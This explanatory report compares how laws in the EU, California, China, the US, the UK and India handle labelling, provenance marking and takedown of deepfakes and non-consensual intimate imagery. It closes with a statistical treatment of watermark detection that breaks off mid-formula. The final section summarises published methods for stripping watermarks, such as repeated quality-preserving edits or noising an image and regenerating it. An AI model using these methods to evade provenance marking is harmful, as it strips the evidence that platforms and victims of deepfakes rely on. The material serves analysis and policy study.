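# Labelling or removing synthetic media: how disclosure, provenance and takedown duties compare

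## The three duties and the harms they are meant to stop

Synthetic media are images, video or audio that an AI system has generated or substantially altered. Much of this material is harmless. Lawmakers worry chiefly about deepfakes and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Deepfakes are synthetic media that show a real person, place or event and could pass as authentic, such as a cloned voice asking a relative for money. NCII is sexual or nude imagery, real or synthetic, of an identifiable person, made or shared without that person's consent. A realistic fake nude of a real person who did not consent to it is both. A genuine private photograph that a former partner posts online without consent is only NCII.

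People used synthetic media to make sexual images from early on. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) begins its history in December 2017, when Reddit users ran a face-swapping model to make dozens of fake nudes of famous women. Eight years later, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to produce thousands of sexualised images of women and girls. The early software required technical skill and gave uneven results. Today someone without that skill can upload one photograph to a nudification tool, an app or website that turns an ordinary picture into a nude one, and get the result within minutes.

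An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. A company can keep that file on its own servers and let people use the model through a website, where it can refuse requests, keep records and mark the output. Or it can publish the file, making the model "open-weight". Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own computer and modify it, without going through the company to make a picture. IISD, a policy institute, notes in its summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 that misuse of open-weight models is particularly hard to prevent and trace.

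### Where each duty acts

A disclosure duty requires someone to tell viewers that content is synthetic, using a label they can see or hear. A provenance mandate requires someone to attach or preserve machine-readable information about where content came from. That information may be a watermark, which is a signal hidden in the content that a matching detector can read, or signed metadata that travels with the file. A removal duty requires a platform to take content down, usually within a fixed time after a notice. Some laws add a stay-down duty, which requires the platform to block new uploads of the same content.

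People often confuse labels with hidden marks, which show viewers nothing until an app or platform reads them and displays a message. For that reason, a publisher in the EU cannot substitute a mark for the label, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* makes clear.

*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, divides the life of synthetic content into creation, publication and consumption. To compare legal duties, it helps to divide creation further, because the firm that trains a model, the firm that builds an app on it and the person who uses the app may not know one another.

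| Link in the chain | What happens there | Duty that can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains a model and offers it as a service or a download | Provenance mandate, if the law reaches this far back |
| Tool provider | Builds the model into an app, website or chatbot | Provenance mandate |
| User | Makes the content and decides to publish it | Disclosure duty |
| Platform | Hosts the content and spreads it | Removal duty, and sometimes a duty to label |
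| Viewer | Sees or hears the content | None |

European Union law covers most of this chain. The AI Act covers the generation of content, and the Digital Services Act covers its later spread on platforms. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) starts from this division. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain who has which duties under the AI Act. The "provider" of a generative tool must mark its output. The "deployer", a person or organisation that uses the tool other than for private purposes, must label deepfakes by the time a viewer is first exposed to them. A platform that only hosts other people's content is neither, and the Commission merely encourages it to keep marks and labels intact.

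The Digital Services Act adds a duty for platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce the risks their services create, and it lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one measure for doing so. The law firm Taylor Wessing reads this as favouring transparency over deletion, with a label as the main remedy for a deepfake that is deceptive but otherwise lawful. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) describes labelling as part of a longer compliance chain that connects providers, deployers, platforms and end users. A failure early in the chain can leave those further along with nothing to work from.

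### Harms that need belief and harms that do not

Viewers learn from a truthful label only that the scene on the screen did not happen. How much that helps depends on how the media causes harm.

Fraud and election deception both depend on people believing that synthetic media is genuine. An employee transfers money because the cloned voice of a manager seems genuine, and a false confession or a false announcement that a candidate has withdrawn changes votes only among people who believe it. Most of the aims that the European Commission gives for the AI Act's transparency rules concern harms of this type: impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation and fraud. A label prevents these harms if people see it in time and trust it.

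Synthetic sexual images of a real person seem to cause harm even when viewers know they are fake. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, point out that the output of nudification software often looks fake, and that many of the tools and their users already label it "AI-generated" or add a caption saying that it does not show the person in question. The harms they list still occur, including psychological injury, damage to reputation, financial cost and a retreat from online life. Participants in *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) described families and neighbours blaming and sanctioning a woman even when they know the content is fake. The philosopher Claire Benn offers an argument that does not depend on anyone being fooled. She argues that an image can be "of us" in two ways, that a deepfake can be of us in both, and that this explains why the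 depicted person can object to its very creation.

Some legislators have drawn the same line. California passed two deepfake laws in 2019, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2019), a law firm, noted that a disclaimer was a defence under the election law but not under the law on sexual deepfakes. The California Legislature's *Deepfake pornography* (2025) amended the latter and kept that rule. The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, a bill the US Senate passed in January 2026, goes further, with a formal finding that the harms to people in sexual forgeries "are not mitigated through labels". This finding is the lawmakers' conclusion rather than a measurement, but some survey evidence points the same way. In *Deepfake Privacy*, Kugler and Pace (2021) found that Americans judged sexual deepfakes no less wrongful when a label called them fictional, whereas the label made a substantial difference for non-sexual ones.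 However, they asked the public about wrongfulness and did not ask the people depicted how much they suffered.

There is no clean line between the harms a label can prevent and those it cannot. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026) describes a harm-based account of why deepfakes are wrong, under which some may not harm their subjects at all once the manipulation is clear. Even with a fake nude, a label could prevent the extra damage done when a parent or employer takes it for a real photograph. But a clearly labelled video can still humiliate a politician.

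It seems better to estimate what proportion of the harm a label can prevent. Suppose a share *b* of the harm from a piece of content comes from people believing it is real, and a label reaches and convinces a share *p* of the audience. If harm is roughly proportional to audience size, the label can prevent at most about *p × b* of it. With invented numbers, a label that convinces half the viewers could prevent up to 45% of the harm from a fake where *b* is 0.9, but only 10% where *b* is 0.2. Making labels more visible raises *p* but does not change *b*.

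All this is a hypothesis, and evidence could disprove either half of it. Experiments might show that labels do protect people depicted in sexual deepfakes, perhaps because viewers become less willing to share the images. They might also show that a labelled political fake still sways viewers, in which case disclosure would fail even against the harm it is meant to stop.

### A candidate and a pupil

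Three days before a local election in an EU country, a fake video shows a candidate for mayor announcing that she is leaving the race. A consultant for a rival made it with a commercial video generator and posted it on one of the largest platforms.

The provenance mandate applies first. The company behind the generator had to make sure that the file carried a machine-readable mark before the consultant received it. The consultant, who was acting in a professional capacity, then had to add a visible label by the time the first voter saw the clip. He has a strong reason not to, since a label would defeat his purpose. The platform may have to label the clip itself as part of its duty to reduce risks, and the hidden mark could help it find the clip if the mark has survived and the platform checks for it. Being a deceptive fake does not by itself start a deadline for the video's removal. The candidate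 would have to show that the clip breaks some other law, such as a rule on defamation or elections, and she has three days to do so.

Suppose instead that the maker is an unpaid supporter of the rival, acting alone. The European Commission treats a private individual who generates deepfakes and spreads them on social media as engaged in personal activity, which the AI Act exempts from the deployer's duty. The Act therefore doesn't require the supporter to label the deepfake for voters, though the tool's provider must still mark the file.

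If the supporter runs an open-weight model on a home computer, the mark is likely to be missing too. Under the Commission's guidelines, the marking duty does not apply to those who publish only a model, though the guidelines encourage them to build marks in. The duty does apply to a developer who packages the model as a finished open-source application, but a person who controls the code can remove the marking step. Only the platform is then left to catch the fake, and it must do so without a mark in the file.

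The other example concerns a 15-year-old pupil in the United States whose classmate puts her yearbook photograph through a nudification tool and posts the result on a social network.

A provenance mandate, if one applied here, would fall on the tool's operator. A provenance mark might later help an investigator establish that the image is synthetic, but the pupil's classmates probably know that already. A disclosure duty would fall on the boy who posted the image, but if he complied, people at the school would still see a fake nude of her, with a label on it. European law would not require him to label it, because his use is private.

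Only the removal duty changes her position. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gives the person depicted, or someone authorised to act for her, the right to send the platform a written removal request. The request must include a signature, enough information to find the image, a short statement that she did not consent, and contact details. The platform then has 48 hours from receipt to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the process. A platform often cannot tell from an image whether an adult agreed to it. Her age removes that difficulty, because consent is no defence for a sexually explicit image of a child, which is illegal under separate federal law.

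Almost nothing in this last account would change if the classmate had used a model on his own computer. The person requesting removal does not have to explain how the image was made, and the platform does not need a watermark to act on the request. But someone has to find the picture before the platform's deadline starts running, and Ding and Suresh object that this puts the work on victims, many of whom are unwilling or unable to do it. The platform also cannot remove copies saved on other pupils' phones, and the boy can make another image the same evening.

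### Four tests for comparing the designs

The three duties differ in whether they bind the person who causes the harm. The EU's disclosure duty covers the paid consultant but not the private supporter or the classmate. Provenance mandates bind a tool's provider, which is a sensible target when it is a large company whose customers misuse its product, but a poor one when it set up the tool for abuse. Removal duties bind a platform that may have had no part in making the content, so other laws must deal with the person who made it.

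Marks and labels act sooner than removal, at least on paper, because they are due before anyone sees the content, while removal always comes after some exposure. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025), an analysis of illegal content on five platforms, found that removal within one day cut exposure significantly, but removal after more than 46 days did nothing to curb the spread. According to the same study, a legal deadline shortens only the time between notice and removal, not the time the content circulates before anyone reports it.

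The false positive rate measures how often a duty errs against lawful speech. It is the share of unmarked or lawful items that a detector or notice system wrongly flags. The harm from an error depends on the duty. A mistaken "AI-generated" label on genuine footage of a police beating discredits true evidence but leaves it online, whereas a mistaken removal takes it away. The duties also create different incentives. The TAKE IT DOWN Act protects a platform from liability if it removes lawful material in good faith and penalises it for failing to remove what it should, so deletion is the safer choice in a doubtful case. It therefore matters a great deal whether an uploader can file a counter-notice, a formal objection that may lead to the content's return.

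The three duties differ in how much they depend on the maker's cooperation. A duty can bind the right person and still achieve nothing if that person ignores it and nobody can find him. Stanford researchers writing for the Partnership on AI (2024) recommended prominent labels on AI-generated images of child abuse, but acknowledged that the people who circulate such images generally have no incentive to apply them, and that a label may give them more reason to alter the file. A hidden mark requires less of the maker, who only has to use a tool that applies one and then leave the file alone. A removal duty requires nothing of the maker, but someone has to complain. NIST distinguishes harms to particular individuals from harms spread thinly across society. The pupil knows that she is the victim and has a strong reason to send a notice, whereas the voters who believed the false withdrawal may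 not learn that anything was wrong until after they have voted.

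## What the laws in force require

Most of these laws are new. China's labelling measures took effect in September 2025, and the last grace period for marking under the EU's AI Act ended on 2 December 2026. There is little enforcement or case law yet, so the texts are the main evidence of whom legislators chose to burden, which event starts the duty, and which mistakes they penalise.

### Marking and labelling under the EU AI Act

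Article 50 of the AI Act contains both the provider's duty to mark and the deployer's duty to label. The marking duty, in Article 50(2), covers synthetic audio, images, video and text. It arises when the system produces the output, whether or not the output deceives anyone. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible" (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), and providers may take account of cost and the state of the art. A provider has therefore probably not broken the law if its marks fail under a kind of editing that no affordable technique can withstand.

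The duty does not cover tools that only assist with standard editing or leave the user's input substantially unchanged, nor systems that the law authorises for investigating crime. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), the European Commission's final guidelines of 20 July 2026 also exclude translations, source code, short outputs and the intermediate steps of a closed production process, although the finished product still needs a mark. A business can also leave material unmarked if it does not intend to share the output outside the organisation, runs the system in a controlled environment and has safeguards against misuse. This last exclusion is not available for tools open to the public.

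The labelling duty in Article 50(4) has applied since 2 August 2026. The marking duty applied from that date only to new systems, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave generators already on the market until 2 December, when a ban on nudification systems also took effect. During those four months, a company could have to label a video made with a tool whose provider did not have to mark it, and a platform searching for unlabelled deepfakes had fewer marks to find.

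The AI Act's labelling duty is also not retroactive. It depends on the date of generation for images, audio and video, so a deepfake made in July 2026 needs no label even if someone posts it in December. For AI-written text on matters of public interest, it depends on the date of publication.

Under the Act, a deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles an existing person, object, place or event and that someone could wrongly take for authentic. The guidelines extend "existing" to things that could plausibly exist, so a photorealistic portrait of an invented person counts. Whether something falsely appears authentic depends on context and what the audience expects. Film-makers are unlikely to need a label for an AI-generated background, but they must disclose a digital replica of an actor. An advertiser can show a product against an artificial background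 without a label, but must add one if AI makes the product itself look better than it is.

Artists and satirists may put the notice somewhere unobtrusive, such as the credits. But a work that both informs and entertains counts as informative and needs a standard label, as does every advertising example in the guidelines. Deployers must also repeat the disclosure if people are likely to join partway through, as radio listeners do.

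A breach of Article 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €10 billion can therefore be fined up to €300 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000. A fine of that size may not deter a small firm whose product sells because its output carries no sign of being AI-generated.

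The Act lets providers choose the technique, and a voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, is meant to help them. Signatories take on no obligations beyond those in the Act, according to the European Commission's questions and answers about the code, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. One part of the code covers marking and detection by providers, and the other covers labels and offers deployers an optional EU icon in three variants.

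The code's first draft, published in December 2025, said that no single marking technique was sufficient. It called for signed metadata in the file and an imperceptible watermark in the content, with a stored fingerprint or log where these fell short. Signed metadata such as Content Credentials, which follow a standard from the industry coalition C2PA, can record which tool made a file and how people edited it later, but a screenshot doesn't preserve it. A watermark carries much less information but may survive a screenshot.

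The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the final code adequate in July 2026. Authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow the code, and may count adherence in their favour when setting a fine, though it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Companies that do not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means. Reed Smith adds that providers need an interoperability solution for watermark detection by 2 February 2027. Interoperability matters because a detector that reads only one company's watermark is of little help to a platform that receives files from hundreds of tools.

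### California and China extend the duty along the chain

California's AI Transparency Act, operative since 2 August 2026, lets users decide whether to add a visible label to synthetic media. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), the Act binds companies whose generative systems are publicly accessible in the state and have more than one million monthly visitors or users. These companies must embed a "latent disclosure" in every image, video and audio file, with a unique identifier, the system's name and version, and the date. They must also offer users the option of a "manifest disclosure", a conspicuous label that is very hard to remove. Someone who makes a fake video could decline this label without breaking the Act, though other laws might still apply.

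Each company must also run a free public detection tool that accepts uploaded files and links, so anyone can check whether that company's system made a suspicious clip. A negative result is weak evidence because it shows only that the tool found no mark from that one company.

The Act requires a provider that licenses its system to bind the licensee by contract to keep the latent disclosure working. If the provider learns that the licensee has disabled the disclosure, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. Only public authorities can sue. The Act does not cover text, and it exempts services that offer only video games, television, films or similar material that users did not make.

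Further duties take effect in two later stages. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must detect provenance data in the content they carry and show it to users, and websites that host generative systems may not knowingly offer systems that don't add the latent disclosure to their output. From 1 January 2028, manufacturers of cameras and recorders must let customers include provenance data in what they capture. Marks on genuine recordings could be more reliable than marks on fakes, because honest photographers have a reason to keep them.

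These terms may change. On 3 August 2026 the state legislature was considering SB 1000, a bill that would remove the one-million-user threshold, drop the visible-label option and cut the 96 hours to 72. A second bill, AB 2713, would revise platforms' duties, including what they must do with provenance data when a user downloads a file.

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued in March 2025, took effect on 1 September 2025. Companies that offer generative services must put an implicit label in the file's metadata, and must add a visible or audible label where the content could confuse or mislead the public. Platforms must check what users upload and label it according to the evidence. If the metadata identifies the content as synthetic, the platform labels it as synthetic. If the metadata is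 missing but the uploader declares the content synthetic, the platform labels it as possibly synthetic. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration but the platform detects traces of generation, it labels the content as suspected synthetic.

This graded wording seems a sensible way to limit the harm from false positives. A platform does less damage by wrongly marking genuine footage of a police beating as "suspected" than by stating that AI made it. The EU and California have no equivalent scale.

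The Chinese measures also require ordinary users to declare synthetic content when they post it. The AI Act exempts personal activity, so a candidate's unpaid supporter need not label his video in the EU, but the Chinese measures have no such exemption. A generator's provider may supply a file without the visible label if the user asks, but it must first explain the user's duty to label and then keep a log for at least six months. The measures prohibit maliciously deleting, forging or hiding labels. They set no fines and leave punishment to the authorities under other laws.

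### Removal within 48 hours in the United States and the United Kingdom

The criminal part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act applies to the person who publishes an image, and its removal part applies to platforms.

The criminal part, in force since 19 May 2025, makes it a federal offence to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor. For images of adults, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm and that the image is not a matter of public concern. Threatening to publish is also an offence. The Justice Department has secured a conviction, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling.

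The Act covers a synthetic image if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not distinguish it from an authentic one. A crude fake may therefore fall outside the definition, even though the harm does not depend on viewers being fooled. The Act also does not settle whether a realistic image is still covered if it carries a prominent "AI-generated" label.

The removal requirements took effect on 19 May 2026. They cover services open to the public that primarily provide a forum for user-generated content, along with those that make non-consensual intimate images available in the regular course of business. The second category includes dedicated abuse sites even if users do not supply the material. Email services, broadband providers and sites whose operators mainly select the content themselves are exempt. Under FTC guidance, messaging and gaming platforms are covered.

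Only a request from the person depicted, or someone authorised to act for her, starts the 48-hour deadline. The duty to remove copies covers only known identical ones. If the pupil's classmate crops the fake nude or adds a caption, it is arguably a different image, and the pupil would have to send another request.

The FTC's guidance goes somewhat further than the Act. In it, the FTC advises platforms to give each request a tracking number, accept requests from people without an account, and consider hash matching, which compares short fingerprints of files to find copies of a known image without storing the image. Hash matching could keep removed material from returning, but the guidance is only advice, and the Act does not require platforms to keep removed material down.

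The Act protects good-faith removal but provides for no counter-notice and sets no penalty for a false request, so an uploader who objects has only whatever appeal the platform chooses to offer. The FTC (2026) puts the maximum civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. If keeping a doubtful post is worth one dollar to a platform, and the regulator catches and fully penalises one wrongful refusal in a thousand, the expected penalty for refusing a valid request is about $53. Deletion is then cheaper whenever the chance that the request is valid exceeds roughly 2%. These inputs are invented, but they would have to change a great deal before the platform had a financial reason to look closely at a weak request.

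The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has the same 48-hour limit, but its duty concerns a service's system as a whole. Section 100, in force since 29 June 2026, amends the Online Safety Act 2023. It requires search services and services on which users share content to operate "proportionate systems and processes" for removing reported intimate images or keeping them out of search results. A platform that misses one deadline despite a sound process has therefore not necessarily broken the law.

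The person reporting must declare that the content is an intimate image shared unlawfully, that they are its subject or act for the subject, and that the report is truthful and made in good faith. The service must then deal with the reported image and any other content it identifies as "the same, or substantially the same". This duty would probably cover a cropped copy, which an American platform could leave up.

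British law also expressly exempts a platform from the deadline if it considers that the content is not an unlawfully shared intimate image, or that the person reporting it is neither the subject nor acting for the subject. This should make lawful material somewhat safer from removal than it is in the United States. But the Act creates a fast-track complaints procedure only for people who report images, so uploaders have to use the ordinary complaints route under the Online Safety Act.

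Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its global annual revenue. Criminal liability arises only after Ofcom has formally decided that a service must take certain steps on intimate images. A company or person that then fails to comply without a reasonable excuse commits an offence. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026) describes two further powers that the government may use. It can designate "trusted flaggers" to report images to platforms and internet access providers. It can also create what would amount to a stay-down duty by setting up a register of intimate images that services must remove and keep off their sites, with penalties of up to £3 million.

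The British rule is in force, but Ofcom has not finished the detailed instructions for meeting it. Ofcom (2026) announced in September that it would consult by the end of the year on adding the 48-hour duty to its codes of practice. In mid-October the consultation was still on Ofcom's list of upcoming publications, according to Reed Smith's tracker, *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. Separate code measures on hash matching have applied since 30 September to large general search services and certain higher-risk services on which users share content. A service can use another method if it shows that it works equally well. These measures do not require a new report each time, so they have much of the effect of a stay-down duty for images already in a database. On 26 October Ofcom opened its first two investigations under the associated enforcement programme.

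### A bill on voice and likeness

The American and British removal rules cover only intimate images. The NO FAKES Act, a bill before the US Senate, would extend takedown to realistic digital replicas of anyone's voice or appearance. Donaldson (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, writes that the bill would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and appearance, and would make people or companies liable for producing or distributing an unauthorised replica. The right would last for up to 70 years after death. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reports that liability would range from $5,000 per work for individuals to $750,000 per work for online services that do not comply.

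In the United States, such a law would give the candidate in the fake withdrawal video a remedy that no label can provide. She could object to the use of her face and voice without proving defamation or a breach of election law. But the platform would have a harder decision than it does with a fake nude, because it would have to judge whether the replica is realistic enough and whether she had licensed it. It would also have to judge whether an exception for protected speech applies, since a politician could send the same notice about a satire.

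The 2026 NO FAKES bill offers more protection against mistakes than the TAKE IT DOWN Act. It includes a counter-notification, penalties for knowing misrepresentation, and a new exclusion for nonprofit libraries, archives and educational institutions, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). Any licence a person grants under the bill must be in writing and describe the intended uses, and during the person's lifetime it cannot run for more than ten years.

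The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act unanimously by voice vote on 18 June 2026. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reported that a few senators had raised First Amendment concerns but thought they could resolve them before a full vote. The Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* (2026) lists the bill's latest action as placement on the Senate calendar on 24 June. Placement makes a bill eligible for a full Senate vote but does not schedule one.

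### Labels and removal in the same law

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, whether a platform should label or remove content depends on whether the content is illegal. For deceptive but lawful deepfakes, the relevant provision is Article 35(1)(k), on prominent marking by the largest platforms. Taylor Wessing notes that it covers manipulated media even if nobody used AI to make it, which avoids some disputes about how a file was made. The platform must also find unlabelled deepfakes itself, which the firm expects to be costly and to take continuing work as generators improve. Marking is only one of the measures the Act lists, so a platform could presumably defend not labelling by showing that other measures reduce the risk just as well.

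The Act requires every hosting service to accept notices of illegal content from anyone, but sets no deadline in hours for acting on them. A sufficiently precise notice can give the service knowledge of the illegal content, and if the service then fails to act promptly, it risks losing its protection from liability. The service must give the uploader a statement of reasons, and on all but the smallest platforms the uploader can challenge the decision through an internal complaints system or an out-of-court dispute body. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. These rules have applied in full since February 2024. They protect uploaders much better than the TAKE IT DOWN Act does, but a victim cannot know how long removal will take. The result can also vary by country, because national law often decides whether a deepfake is illegal.

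India requires both labelling and removal, with far shorter deadlines. Its government amended the Information Technology Rules on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect ten days later. They cover computer-created or computer-altered audio and visual material that seems real and portrays a person or event in a way viewers are likely to find indistinguishable from the genuine thing. Routine editing in good faith, such as colour correction or compression, is exempt. Services that let people create such material must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or another mark of its origin. They may not let users remove the label or the embedded information. An earlier draft would have required the label to fill at least a tenth of the picture, but the government dropped that rule.

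Large social media platforms must also ask each uploader whether the content is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label the content if it is synthetic. These duties are close to those in the Chinese system, but without the graded wording.

The removal deadlines apply to unlawful content whether or not AI made it. A platform has three hours, down from 36, to comply with a court order or government notice, and two hours, down from 24, to act on an individual's complaint about nudity, sexual content or impersonation, including artificially altered images. A platform that breaks the rules can lose its statutory immunity for what its users post.

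Removal this fast helps victims, judging by what the audit of takedown delays found about removal within a day. A platform in the United States or the UK can take two days and still comply. But two hours is very little time to decide whether an adult consented to an image or whether an impersonation is satire. A small service would need staff on duty all night or a system that deletes content before anyone reviews it. The three-hour limit raises a different worry because it also applies to the government's own notices, which may concern criticism of the government.

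### The regimes compared

The table gives the position in early December 2026, except that the Californian terms are those of 3 August 2026, before any later amendment.

| Regime | Who is bound | Trigger and deadline | Main exceptions or safeguards | Penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, marking | Providers of generative systems | Generation of the output | Assistive editing, translations, source code, some internal business uses | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems |
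| EU AI Act, labelling | Deployers, except in personal activity | First exposure of a viewer to a deepfake | Lighter notice for creative and satirical works | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | 2 August 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Generative services with over one million monthly users; later platforms, hosts of generative systems and device makers | Generation of the output; 96 hours to revoke a non-compliant licence | Text; games, films and similar services without user-made content | $5,000 per violation per day | 2 August 2026, then January 2027 and January 2028 |
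| China's labelling measures | Generative services, platforms and users | Generation and upload | File without visible label at the user's request, with a log | Set by other laws | 1 September 2025 |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal | Platforms for user-generated content; sites that regularly offer NCII | Valid request; 48 hours, including known identical copies | Email, broadband, preselected content; no counter-notice | Up to $53,088 per violation | 19 May 2026 |
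| UK Crime and Policing Act | User-to-user and search services | Report; 48 hours, including substantially similar copies | Refusal if the image is not unlawful or the reporter is not entitled | Up to 10% of global revenue; criminal offence for defying Ofcom's decision | 29 June 2026; codes still to come |
| EU Digital Services Act | Hosting services; extra duties for the largest platforms | Risk assessment for labels; notice for illegal content, with no fixed hours | Statement of reasons, complaints system, outside dispute body | Up to 6% of turnover | February 2024 in full |
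| India's 2026 rules | Generative services and platforms | Creation or upload for labels; two or three hours for removal | Routine good-faith editing | Loss of immunity for users' posts | 20 February 2026 |
| US NO FAKES bill | Makers and distributors of replicas, including platforms | Unauthorised replica; notice to the platform | Protected speech, libraries and education; counter-notification | $5,000 to $750,000 per work | Not law; on the Senate calendar since 24 June 2026 |

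## Theory and laboratory tests of watermarks

A provenance mandate helps only if the mark remains readable after people crop, compress and repost the file. A watermark should survive this better than signed metadata, but how much better depends on how much damage the detector can tolerate without flagging unmarked images, and on how much a person can change a picture without spoiling it.

### Detection as a statistical test

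Many image watermarks hide a short string of bits, for example 32 ones and zeros, by altering the picture too slightly for people to notice. To check an image for a string of *k* bits, a detector extracts *k* bits from the image and compares them with the string. It flags the image when at least *t* of them match, because editing flips some of the bits and requiring a perfect match would miss many marked images.

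An unmarked image also yields *k* bits, and some of them match by luck. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, treat these bits as independent coin tosses. There are then 2ᵏ equally likely strings, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of them that agree with the expected string in *t* or more places:

FPR = [C(*k*, *t*) + C(*k*, *t* + 1) + … + C(*k*, *k*)] / 2ᵏ

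Here C(*k*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* bits from *k*. For *k* = 32 and *t* = 28, the numerator is 35,960 + 4,960 + 496 + 32 + 1 = 41,449, and the denominator is about 4.29 billion. An unmarked image therefore has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing the test, so a platform that checks 100 million unmarked uploads will wrongly flag roughly 965 of them.

This strictness costs detections. The detector tolerates at most four flipped bits. If editing flips each bit with a probability of 10%, it still finds the mark about 79% of the time, but at 30% it finds the mark only about 2% of the time. The developer can accept fewer matches or hide more bits, with these results under the same formula:

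| Matches required | Wrong flags per 100 million unmarked images | Marks found when 10% of bits flip | Marks found when 30% of bits flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 of 32 | About 1 million | 99.9% | 49% |
| 28 of 32 | About 965 | 79% | 2% |
| 70 of 96 | About 400 | Nearly 100% | 31% |

The first row shows the threshold that Zhao and colleagues chose for their own tests. It performs far better on edited images but wrongly flags many more unmarked ones. If a million marked and lightly edited images arrived along with the 100 million unmarked ones, the detector would find nearly all of the million but also wrongly flag about a million others, so about half of its flags would be mistakes. With the 28-bit threshold, about one flag in 800 would be a mistake.

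The 96-bit design does better than the 28-of-32 test on every count, but hiding more bits usually changes the picture more, which a company that competes on picture quality will be reluctant to accept. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), an account of Google's watermark, describes a trade-off between image quality, robustness and payload (the hidden message).

All of these figures depend on the coin-toss assumption. A real extractor may not satisfy it, so a developer also has to measure the false positive rate on real photographs. The formula also limits only accidental matches, not how often someone can plant a mark on purpose.

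Developers can add a watermark to a finished picture, which works with any generator, or retrain part of the model so that its output always carries the mark. They can also shape the random noise from which most image generators start, so that the mark influences the whole composition. With an open-weight model, a user may be able to switch the marking off. The removal studies instead cover attempts to remove a mark that is already in the image.

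### Two proofs that marks can be removed

A "strong" watermark is one that an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase without clearly making the output worse. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that no such watermark can exist if the attacker can both judge whether a changed image or text is still as good an answer to the original request and make small random changes that sometimes preserve its quality.

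The attacker makes a small change, keeps it only if the result is at least as good, and repeats. Zhang and colleagues also assume that such a chain of changes can reach the whole range of good outputs without getting stuck near its starting point. After enough steps, the result depends very little on the marked original. A detector with a low false positive rate can flag only a tiny fraction of all good outputs, so the attacker's final version is about as unlikely to be flagged as an unmarked image. In the 32-bit example, the chance of a flag is about one in 100,000. Keeping the detector secret makes no difference, because the attacker never uses it.

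Whether the assumption holds depends on what "quality" means. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone removing a mark from an essay can use any essay that would earn the same grade, not just a paraphrase of the original. The consultant who faked the mayoral candidate's withdrawal has less freedom, since he needs her face, her voice and roughly the same announcement. He can still vary the lighting, the background, the camera angle and the exact wording, so the assumption probably holds for most deepfakes.

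Watermarking and the attack both require several good outputs to choose from, so a request with a single right answer is not a counterexample to the proof. A stronger objection is that the attack may take too much computation. The proof shows that the attack is efficient if random changes spread quickly through the good outputs, but how quickly they do so in high-resolution video is an empirical question.

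Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three text watermarks. They measured each mark's strength as the number of standard deviations above the level expected in unmarked writing. The averages fell from 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 to 1.6, 1.5 and 0.7, all below the usual cut-off for detection of 1.645. They also used the language model GPT-4 to compare the texts before and after the attack, and it rated the originals only slightly better, by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1. The same method removed two image watermarks with minor loss of quality.

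The two assumptions also become easier to satisfy as AI improves. A model that can produce good work can usually assess it too, so attackers can assess quality more accurately as generation improves. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect the advantage to shift from defenders to attackers.

"Weak" watermarks, which resist only a specified set of changes such as compression or a modest crop, are still possible. They can keep AI output out of training data, help trace an exact file, and make cheating or misinformation harder, but they won't stop a determined attacker.

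Zhao and colleagues assume less about the attacker, but their result covers only watermarks that change an image's pixels by no more than a fixed total distance, Δ. The attacker adds enough random noise to the image, or to a compressed representation of it, to obscure the mark. A generative model then rebuilds a clean image. The attacker doesn't need to know the watermarking scheme or have access to the detector.

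If σ is the amount of noise and *L* is how much the compressed representation shrinks or stretches the mark, then any detector with a false positive rate of ε must miss at least this share of the attacked images:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) − *L*Δ/σ)

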